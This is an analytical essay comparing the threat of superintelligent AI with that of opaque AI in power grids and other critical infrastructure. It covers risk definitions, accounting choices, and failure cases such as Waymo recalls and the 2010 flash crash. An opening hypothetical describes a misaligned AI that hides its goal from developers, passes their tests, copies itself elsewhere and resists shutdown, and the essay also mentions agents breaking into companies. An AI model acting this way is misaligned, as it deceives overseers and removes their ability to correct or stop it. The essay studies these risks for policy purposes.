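# Superintelligent AI and Opaque AI in Critical Infrastructure: Which Is the Greater Threat?

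## The two threats and how they came to be compared

Artificial intelligence could do large-scale harm in two ways. A system far more capable than any human could escape human control and do irreversible damage. Or a more ordinary system, whose workings nobody can inspect, could fail or be hacked after a power company, hospital or bank has come to depend on it. Regulators and funders have limited money and attention, and since 2023 people have argued over which danger deserves more of both.

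Suppose that on a hot August evening a power company's control software, which includes a machine-learning model, disconnects a high-voltage line carrying its normal load. The current shifts onto neighbouring lines, two of them overload and switch off automatically, and within minutes several million people have no electricity. The engineers have the readings that went into the model and the command that came out, but they cannot find out why those readings led to that command. So they cannot tell whether the model would issue it again, and while they investigate, the network has to be run by hand by staff who have seldom done it.

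This blackout is invented, but its elements all appear in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance that the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued in December 2025 with partners in five other countries. The agencies warn that models that are hard to explain lengthen recovery, that tighter coupling between automated actions raises the risk of cascading failure, and that operators who rely on AI lose the skill of running equipment manually.

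Suppose instead that a company trains a system that outperforms the best specialists at nearly every mental task, and puts it in charge of the company's own research. Training has left the system with an aim slightly different from the one its developers intended, a fault known as misalignment. The system works out that they would retrain it if they noticed, so it hides the aim and passes their tests. Over some months it copies itself to computers elsewhere, acquires money, and pays or persuades people to do what it cannot do itself. When the developers try to shut it down, turning off any one machine no longer stops it.

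If an opaque AI system causes a blackout, power returns, perhaps within days, and the company replaces the model after an inquiry. Nobody would be in a position to hold an inquiry if humans lost control of a superintelligent AI.

### The basic terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary. Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, set a fairly low bar, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system could meet that definition and still be poor at planning over months or at reading people, which might make it easy to stop. The scenario above requires superintelligent AI in a stricter sense, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The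 term refers only to ability and implies nothing about consciousness or goals.

Opaque AI is AI whose outputs cannot be traced to reasons that its operators can inspect and check. Engineers often call it a "black box". *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor*, an article from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, applies that phrase to systems whose internal processes are either hidden from users or incomprehensible to them. These problems differ because a contract can force a vendor to disclose a simple formula kept as a trade secret, but it cannot make a large neural network comprehensible. Bad record-keeping can also make AI opaque. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks that most utilities would be unable to retrace afterwards which information an AI system had used, which actions it had taken and why.

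Opaque AI can still be assured in some ways. In Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing"), Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, argues that one can judge a particular use of AI without understanding every calculation inside it. He concedes that it can be very hard to explain exactly why a modern model reaches a given decision, but engineers can still test how the model behaves under strain, find where it breaks down and build barriers around it.

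Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger lives or the economy, including power, water, transport, health care, finance and communications. Much of it runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. A common official definition, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *operational technology*, includes industrial control systems, fire controls and the mechanisms that lock and unlock doors. NIST says every critical infrastructure contains some operational technology. Because this technology turns a computer's output into a physical event, a bad command to a breaker can cut off power before anyone has read it, whereas a bad demand forecast costs a utility money.

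An intermediate harm is larger than an individual accident but does not permanently damage humanity. The standard example is a long national blackout. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Opaque infrastructure AI and superintelligent AI might each, in principle, cause either intermediate or existential harms. "Superintelligent" and "opaque" describe an AI system, while "intermediate" and "existential" describe an outcome, so the definitions do not tie each kind of system to one kind of harm. The two threats can also overlap, since a superintelligent system built with current methods would very probably be opaque, and somebody might well connect it to a power grid.

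### How the dispute arose

The idea of superintelligence is much older than the debate about it. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who, according to a colleague's 1958 recollection, had talked about machines that improve their own design. Irving John Good developed the idea in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide audience in 2014.

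Concern about superintelligent AI reached heads of government in 2023. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word sentence with a long list of signatures. Its *Statement on AI Risk* calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

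The sentence was easy to sign because it gives no mechanism, probability or date and does not use the word "superintelligence". The signatures show that many well-informed people took the danger seriously, but show little about how large they thought it was. The sentence compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so it does not rank that risk above other harms from AI. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted governments to address malicious use and misinformation as well as the threat to human existence.

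The ranking came from critics, who doubted that governments would address both threats. The most careful early statement of their case is *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) by Matt O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He argued that nobody could prove or disprove that superintelligence would arrive, that the predictions rested on assumptions politicians were poorly equipped to check, and that acting on them had drawbacks.

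O'Shaughnessy questioned several assumptions. Forecasters were extrapolating a recent trend, in which more data and computing power produced better systems, but many earlier trends in machine learning had stopped. Even if this one could continue, data and computing might become too expensive. The systems of 2023 made up basic facts and coped badly with unfamiliar events, which suggested to him that reliable ones would need breakthroughs that might never come. Strong performance on some tasks also does not prove general intelligence. He preferred to see AI as one more stage in a decades-long spread of mathematics and data through daily life, a view close to what others later called AI as "normal technology". On that view, the problems are mostly old ones about privacy, fairness and civil rights. He counted opacity among the few new complications, because complex algorithms make errors and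 bias harder to recognise and correct.

From this he drew three questions for political leaders. The first was whether concern about superintelligence diverts resources from concrete problems. His example was the voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies, which covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and so excluded products already on sale. The second was whether this concern justifies policies with serious drawbacks, such as government licences for training advanced models, which small firms and open-source developers would struggle to obtain. The third was whether it moves decisions into national security forums, where civil society groups and poorer countries are not represented.

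O'Shaughnessy's technical arguments have held up less well than his political ones. He pointed to self-driving cars as an investment that had yet to pay off, but Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that Waymo's driverless service was giving more than half a million rides a week. He also credited supposed AI discoveries to the scientists who had recast the problems for the machine, a claim that is much harder to defend after the mathematical results of late 2026. He still has a point about made-up facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, found that one of the strongest current models guessed at 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. His three questions about how to divide scarce attention do not depend on these technical arguments, and they would need answers even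 if superintelligence were certain to arrive.

Positions on both sides hardened in late 2025. On October 22 the Future of Life Institute launched a second statement. Unlike the first, it named superintelligence, and it called for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely, and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories, who ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hardin reports that in the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

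James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, published his essay in the magazine Noema that December. O'Shaughnessy had worried that leaders might be misled, and O'Sullivan suspects the motives of the people influencing them. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that companies make themselves look indispensable by warning of catastrophe while racing to build the technology that could cause it, and that regulators end up drafting rules for future systems while existing ones monitor warehouse workers and direct police patrols. He adds that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century.

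That record is a good reason to distrust dates. The argument from motive is weaker. A company can profit from a true warning, and self-interest does not explain why so many professors with nothing to sell signed a call to prohibit the companies' central project. O'Sullivan also offers rather little evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

The neglected harms that O'Shaughnessy and O'Sullivan describe are mainly bias, surveillance, bad working conditions and lost privacy, rather than power cuts or contaminated water. Infrastructure failure became central to the dispute later, as AI spread into physical systems. Several Norwegian commentaries from September 2026 show this newer form of the dispute. Engh-Hellesvik (2026), in *Kunstig intelligens trenger ikke bevissthet for å true samfunnskritiske funksjoner* ("AI does not need consciousness to threaten functions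 critical to society"), finds the question of whether machines will develop their own goals interesting, but does not think it should be the main worry of organisations that run critical infrastructure. That is sensible advice for a water company, which can reduce the risks in its own control room but cannot affect how frontier models are trained. A government or a foundation should not necessarily rank the threats the same way.

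Simen Bakke, an information security adviser in the Norwegian police's IT service, complained twelve days later that people in these debates talk past each other because they do not name the scenario they mean. Bakke (2026), in *KI*, considers it nearly impossible to put a probability on the doomsday scenario because there are no historical data. He notes that its preconditions are demanding, since someone would have to connect AI to operational technology that can do physical damage, and people would have to be unable to stop it. He thinks the scenario is unlikely, and much less likely than an ordinary criminal hack, but recommends precaution because the consequences would be enormous.

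### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on their own, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof as correct by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. AI's uses in infrastructure are more modest but growing. Wilden reports that utilities use it to set maintenance priorities and forecast demand. The grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use it to speed up parts of the process of connecting new power plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. *AI Is Usually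 Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes a US Department of Energy programme that funds tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and found a risk in their "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

People who want to settle the comparison quickly tend to call superintelligence "science fiction" and opaque infrastructure AI "already here", and each label is partly right. Nobody has built a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly everything, and the takeover scenario remains a conjecture. But several things it presupposes already exist, including agents that work for long stretches without supervision and systems that reach results the best human specialists had failed to reach. Bakke adds that AI agents have already cooperated in swarms to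 break into companies, though nobody had told them to do exactly that.

AI in infrastructure today mostly gives advice. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, operators typically use predictive models close to the equipment, largely to spot faults and recommend maintenance, and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mainly in business offices. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Some modern controllers near the bottom of the control hierarchy do run small models that balance loads directly. Wilden reports that wider adoption is held back because utilities cannot audit the models' outputs. The regional blackout at the start of this section is therefore also a projection, though it departs much less from present conditions than the takeover does. It assumes that utilities will give opaque models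 more direct control than most such models have today.

### What a ranking has to settle

Ranking the two threats first requires deciding which events count under each. If a superintelligent system brings down the grid, for example, that could count as an infrastructure failure or a loss of control. The next step is to estimate how much damage infrastructure failures do and whether many of them could add up to permanent harm. Estimating the probabilities is even harder because there is a long record of blackouts but no record of machine takeovers.

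The threats may also affect each other. Connecting opaque models to pumps and breakers might create the physical connection that Bakke's doomsday scenario requires. Money spent on one problem might help with the other or leave less funding for it.

The comparison also depends on how one combines these considerations. Bakke judges one danger far more likely but still wants precautions against the other, so a ranking by probability can differ from a ranking by priority. How much they differ depends on how much weight a small chance of an irreversible loss should carry against a larger chance of a recoverable one. It also depends on who is asking, the number of years considered, and what another million dollars or another law could change.

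## Choosing what to count on each side

Two analysts can agree on every fact about AI and still rank the two threats differently. One may look five years ahead and the other a hundred, or one may blame AI for every power cut in which a model played some part. They may also mean different things by "risk", and it makes sense to settle that definition first because all the other comparisons depend on it.

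### Four meanings of "risk"

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists at least four meanings of "risk" in use. A risk can be an unwanted event that may happen, such as an AI takeover, or the cause of such an event, as when people call poor testing a risk. It can also be the event's probability, or the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the risk in this last sense is $5,000 per consultation.

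Formal definitions of risk tend to use expected loss. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for monitoring AI systems, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, in line with NIST's framework for managing AI risks. It adds that a model's risk depends on the conditions of use rather than on the model alone.

Public arguments are less precise about what they compare. A campaigner might say that superintelligence is the greatest risk humanity faces, and a grid engineer might reply that the real risk is opaque software. Both can be right, because the campaigner is ranking an event by how bad it would be, while the engineer is naming a cause and probably means that it is likely to do damage soon. Evidence could settle a dispute between them only if they disagreed about a probability or an expected loss.

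Comparing "superintelligent AI" with "opaque AI" can confuse a risk with a source of risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic documents and lists 13 risks separately from 50 sources of risk. It classes loss of control as a risk and opaque networks as a source. Opacity does harm only when something goes wrong that people could otherwise have caught. The fair comparison is therefore between a catastrophe caused by superintelligence and an infrastructure failure caused or prolonged by opacity.

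Ranking causes and events together also leads to double counting. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts rated 24 risks, and "competitive dynamics" tied with "weapons and cyberattacks" on average severity. Some of the harm from a race between developers comes through weapons and cyberattacks, so adding the two together would count that harm twice.

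### How many years

A five-year comparison matches the length of a budget, and people can check its forecasts while they still matter. But it would leave out superintelligent AI that arrived in year eight, and it also leaves out slow damage, such as operators' fading skill at running equipment by hand. A century covers nearly everything but requires guessing how people will run power grids in 2126. Thirty years is a reasonable compromise for a government, since laws and treaties take time to work and power stations last for decades. An analyst who uses thirty years can still report the first five separately.

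The time horizon should apply only to when the event happens, so a five-year comparison should still include consequences that come later. For example, the harm from extinction in year three includes the loss of every year after it. Cutting off the consequences at year five ignores the difference between a recoverable loss and a permanent one.

If an event has the same probability p every year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a national blackout with a hypothetical 2% yearly chance has about a 10% chance of happening within five years and an 87% chance within a century. The 87% understates the century's damage because blackouts, unlike extinction, can happen more than once, and the expected number is two.

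Comparing a five-year figure with a century figure is one of the two most common errors in this debate. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The same paper cites forecasters who put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century. Spread evenly over the century, 3% is only about 0.15% in five years, so its ratio to 10% is about 1 to 65, rather than the roughly 1 to 3 that comes from comparing the figures directly. An even spread is doubtful, because nearly all the danger from superintelligence comes after somebody builds it. The figures also describe outcomes of very different size.

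### Compared with what

Power cuts and contaminated water happened before AI, so a utility can count either all the harm its models cause or only the harm beyond what human operators and older software would have caused. Suppose a grid company had ten serious outages in the decade before it adopted a model and eight in the decade after, three of which the model caused. The model caused three outages, but if nothing else changed, the company had two fewer than it would have had without the model.

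Comparing the model with the old arrangement is the better guide to whether to keep it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of this kind in European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The total is still worth recording, because eight outages that nobody can explain may last longer than ten that engineers understand, and once staff have lost their manual skills, nobody can observe how well the old arrangement would have done.

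Superintelligent AI does not replace an earlier system whose failures were recorded. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate how often a harm occurred without language models and then add their effect, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than where it creates a new one, such as rogue AI. The increase should be in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

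The baseline also has to stay fixed. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published AI safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company that reasons this way may weaken its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones, and small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. A utility that compares each new model only with last year's could accumulate risk in the same way. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the alternative, a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023.

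Some critics reject added risk as a measure altogether. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *marginal risk is bs* objects that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The objection has some force. If three companies each ran an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 87.5%, but any one of them could truthfully say that withdrawing would lower it only to 75%. This seems a good reason to count total risk for superintelligent AI, and to compare infrastructure AI with how each utility ran before it had any AI.

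### In what unit

Counting deaths works for extinction, but it understates the harm of a blackout that shuts factories for a week and kills few people. Financial losses capture more of that harm, though they mean nothing after extinction. For water and electricity, the length of an outage also matters a great deal, because households and hospitals can cope with a day's outage far more easily than a month's. Deaths, financial losses and duration do not measure whether society can recover.

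A single scale of harm is convenient but hides judgments. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, an outcome counts as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. This equates one death with $100,000, though they concede that such thresholds may not be equivalent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) grades harms by scope and by whether humanity can recover. It classes a regional power failure as "local". Harm is "catastrophic" if it affects about a tenth of the world's people but allows recovery, and "existential" if recovery is impossible. The paper gives a cyberattack that cripples one nation's infrastructure as an example of catastrophic harm, yet only India and China have a tenth of the world's people. A national blackout therefore fits awkwardly into a scheme built around much larger disasters.

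It is safer to record deaths, financial losses and duration separately, mark each harm as recoverable or permanent, and leave the weighting until somebody has to make a decision.

The other common error is to compare the worst case on one side with an average case on the other. If human extinction is compared with an ordinary power cut, superintelligence seems by far the greater threat. Opaque infrastructure AI seems the greater threat if the comparison is between a continent without electricity for months and the typical result of building a more capable AI system, which so far has been a useful product. The remedy is to compare a typical year with a typical year, and a one-in-a-thousand outcome with another that is equally unlikely.

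### Before or after safeguards

Ziosi and colleagues use the standard terms "inherent risk" for the level of risk before safeguards and "residual risk" for the level after them. Inherent risk shows how much depends on the safeguards, while residual risk is what new spending could still reduce.

The comparison goes wrong when an analyst uses inherent risk (before safeguards) for one threat and residual risk (after safeguards) for the other. Infrastructure has visible safeguards. When hackers struck water systems in several American states in July 2026, some utilities took their systems offline and ran them manually, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. It would be unfair to count this fallback but assume that monitoring, access limits and rival AI systems would do nothing to constrain a superintelligent system. It would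 also be unfair to credit AI companies with controls that nobody has yet shown to work on such a system.

"Likely" safeguards should mean those already backed by a law or a budget. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups sued. An analyst who had counted that policy as a safeguard would have underestimated the danger. Safeguards should also be specific. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about a future with "pragmatic mitigations" and admit that the experts may have pictured different policies. If a threat's residual risk is low only because of a programme, that low risk is not a reason to cut the programme.

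### Four borderline cases

Some events could be counted on either side. One test is to ask what would have prevented the harm. A harm counts under opaque infrastructure AI if operators would have prevented it, or ended it much sooner, had they been able to inspect the model's reasons. It counts under superintelligent AI if only a system far more capable than the best humans could have caused it. Harms that meet neither condition need a separate category.

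**An opaque model misjudges grid load.** In an unusual heatwave, a model forecasts too little demand, the operator schedules too few power stations, and a region loses electricity. The blackout counts as harm from opaque infrastructure AI if engineers who could see how the model made its forecast would have noticed that it was treating the week as an ordinary one. Human forecasters also miss heatwaves, so the analyst should subtract the errors they would have made.

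**Criminals use AI to attack a water utility.** *AI in the Breach*, by the security company Dragos, describes how an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a municipal water utility in Mexico. The attacker got into the office network but failed to reach the equipment that runs the water system, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. In August 2026 American agencies warned of AI-generated attack scripts aimed at industrial controllers and called them "an active threat", as Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*.

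Attacks in which hackers use AI against a utility belong in the separate column for misuse, because more transparent AI at the utility wouldn't prevent them and they don't require superintelligence. The exception is an attack that fools an opaque model the utility itself runs. People disagree about where to count AI-assisted attacks. A water regulator would count them under infrastructure because they stop the same pumps. The EU's AI Act, which Uuk and colleagues quote, mentions interference with critical infrastructure among the dangers of general-purpose models, which puts the attacks closer to the frontier developers. Even as misuse, only part of the damage is due to AI, since the experts Sabin interviewed think that AI saves hackers time and expertise without fundamentally changing how they break in.

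**A misaligned agent that is not superintelligent breaks into computer systems.** The break-ins by swarms of agents that Bakke mentions come close to this. The damage goes in the separate column, because people can find such an agent, shut it down and investigate. There is a fair argument for counting it under superintelligence instead, since the fault is the same and the same developers would have to correct it. The break-in itself is still evidence about how likely a more capable system is to escape control. If a utility had installed the agent to run its own equipment and could not follow its reasoning, the harm would count under opaque infrastructure AI.

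**When a superintelligent system acts through infrastructure it has taken over**, the loss counts under superintelligent AI and should appear only there. Using inspectable models in the control room might close one route of attack, but a system of that ability would look for others, and repairing the grid would not bring it back under control. Spending on grid security should still get credit for any route it closes.

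To see how much these placements matter, suppose that over the chosen period the misjudged load accounts for 4 units of expected damage, the criminal attacks for 3, the misaligned agent for 3 and the superintelligent system for 2. These numbers are invented and are the same in every row of the table.

| Criminal attacks count as | Misaligned agent counts as | Opaque infrastructure AI | Superintelligent AI | Looks larger |
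|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 4 | 2 | Opaque |
| Opaque | Opaque | 10 | 2 | Opaque |
| Opaque | Superintelligent | 7 | 5 | Opaque |
| Separate | Superintelligent | 4 | 5 | Superintelligent |
| Superintelligent | Superintelligent | 4 | 8 | Superintelligent |

Moving the misaligned agent out of the separate column is enough to reverse the ranking of the two threats. The gap is widest when both disputed cases count toward the same side. People tend to group them that way because an infrastructure regulator sorts events by what broke, while an agency that oversees AI developers sorts them by whose model was involved.

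## How opaque AI makes infrastructure fail

To decide whether opacity is to blame for a failure, an analyst has to know where an explanation of the model's output would have helped. The hypothetical August blackout, in which a model disconnects a healthy high-voltage line, is simple enough to trace in full.

### From a wrong reading to a blackout

A temperature sensor on the line might stick at 95°C when the wire is at 65°C. A traditional protective relay follows a fixed rule, such as opening the breaker if the current stays above 1,200 amps for two seconds, so an engineer can work out in advance which false readings would trigger it. A neural network may combine several hundred readings, and nobody can list all the combinations that would produce the same command. Several small errors, each within its normal range, might trigger that command, and so might false data from a hacker. HSToday's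 *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column by Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University, describes a hypothetical grid model that receives such data, or faces an unprecedented heatwave, and calculates that cutting off a whole region is the best option.

The network passes the readings through many layers of arithmetic that use millions of learned numbers. Engineers can look up each number, but *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a preprint on opaque AI in infrastructure, explains that there are too many for anyone to trace how a given input led to a given output. Operators in the control room see something like "open breaker 14, confidence 97%". They can't fully rely on the confidence figure, because it can stay high when the input resembles nothing in the training data.

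If a person has to approve the command, they may have thirty seconds, and if the AI gives no reason for it, they can only check the raw readings. *The Black Box Problem* gives the example of a nuclear reactor, where the operator may not have time to check an AI system's recommendation against the sensors. Requiring approval offers little protection when nobody has time to check the command properly. If the command goes straight to the breaker, nobody checks it at all. This may become the usual arrangement, because Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course.

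When an opaque AI model orders a breaker to open, the breaker opens in a fraction of a second, and the current shifts onto neighbouring lines just as fast as if a person or a relay had given the order. As those lines heat up, operators have to decide whether to leave the model running, so they need to predict its next command. They can't do this without a written rule that determines what the system will do. They can either keep a system that might open a second breaker, or switch it off and run the network by hand in the middle of an emergency.

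Restoring power is mostly ordinary engineering, and a utility can do it without understanding the model. Deciding whether to switch the model back on is harder. Engineers can replay the recorded readings and get the same command, but they still won't know which other readings would also produce it. If they retrain the model with that evening's data, they face what *The Black Box Problem* calls "update opacity", the difficulty of understanding why a model behaves differently after an update. The new version might handle the August evening correctly but mishandle a January morning that the old one handled well.

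All this assumes that somebody recorded the readings. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that too many industrial organisations collect too little data from their operational technology to establish what happened in an incident, when or why. He expects AI to make this worse. Companies with thorough monitoring contained ransomware attacks in five days on average, compared with an industry average of 42. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring. Companies that buy it are probably better prepared in other ways too, so the monitoring may not explain the whole gap. Companies can at least fix poor records by installing recording equipment.

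### Conditions the model has not met

Distribution shift occurs when conditions change and a model faces cases unlike its training data. It appears to have affected Waymo's driverless cars on freeways throughout 2026.

On April 19 five driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18 seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo told NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). A car that detects the cones but treats something else as more dangerous needs a different repair from a car that does not detect them. The "and/or" may only reflect a lawyer's caution, or different cars may have gone wrong in different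 ways. Waymo's new software addressed both faults, and by June 29 all its driverless cars had it.

Closed-lane incidents continued after the repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Waymo had changed the software again on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The dates are slightly uncertain. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three cars entered a closed lane on November 5, so either there were two three-car incidents or one of the dates is wrong. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five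 areas where it had offered them, listed in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). At the end of November, it still had no remedy for the closed-lane fault except keeping its 4,488 cars off freeways. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

Roadworks are ordinary, but a car passes few of them per mile, and each has its own arrangement of cones, signs and trucks. A model can therefore train on thousands and still encounter one that differs from them in an important way. Calling this distribution shift is an interpretation, though a natural one. Other faults fit the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

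Opacity helps explain why the same fault kept coming back. An engineer can find a faulty written rule, correct it and show that the correction covers every case of that kind, but can only test a retrained network on more cases. Waymo had the same trouble with school buses. Its cars would stop for a bus and then set off while the bus was still displaying its stop signals, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after the company updated the software. Hand-written software might have needed just as many attempts, since it is hard to write down how to drive.

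### Operators who trust the model or lose practice

Having a person check an AI system's output helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists had the evidence they needed on the screen, and they had more time than a grid operator would have in an emergency.

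People who rely on AI can also lose some of their skill at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the drop. The loss of skill might be worse in control rooms, because doctors perform colonoscopies every day, while a grid operator may go years without a serious emergency.

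Giving operators explanations may not solve the problem. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A plausible explanation for a wrong answer can therefore be worse than no explanation. Fading skill has little to do with opacity, since people also get out of practice when they rely on a machine they understand perfectly.

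### Automatic systems that react to each other

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructs the event. An investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts, and their programs began reselling them to each other. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

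A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can keep growing. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands n times within the minute, counting the first sale. Selling s contracts then adds n × s to the volume, so the program sells an extra 0.09 × n × s in the next minute. If n is 5, each round of extra selling is less than half the size of the one before and the loop dies out, but if n is above about 11, each round is larger than the last. Neither program contains an error, and no one could find this threshold by reading only one of them.

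In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic five-second trading pause stopped the fall in futures prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier.

The selling program's rule fits in one sentence, so opacity inside a model did not cause the flash crash. Regulators still took nearly five months to publish their explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors accused a trader near London of contributing to the crash with fake orders. Opaque models would make such an investigation harder. Investigators can simulate how two written rules interact once they have both, but to simulate two neural networks they would need the networks themselves, which rival companies may refuse to share. A similar failure could happen on a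 power grid if several companies' models adjusted to the same price signal. A grid would also be harder to pause than a market, because supply has to match demand at every moment.

### One fault in many places

Common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail at once because they share a component, such as an AI model or its supplier. If ten utilities each have a 1% chance of failing in a given period, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten install the same model, and that model has a 0.1% chance of a fault that brings them all down at once, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000, which is 10¹⁷ times higher.

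A regulator who inspected the utilities one at a time would miss this increase, because each utility's total risk can still be 1%, with 0.9 percentage points coming from its own problems and 0.1 from the shared fault. The expected number of failures does not change, and the chance that at least one utility fails drops slightly, from 9.6% to 8.7%, because some failures now coincide.

Both sides of the comparison rest on artificial assumptions. Neighbouring utilities already share weather and fuel supplies, so their failures aren't independent even without a shared model. If a storm had a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing down all ten, the shared model would make a joint failure about eleven times as likely, which is a serious increase but far smaller than 10¹⁷. The fault might also affect each utility differently. If it had an independent 50% chance of bringing down each one, the chance of losing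 all ten would be around one in a million. The 0.1% is also an assumption, and a small change in it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

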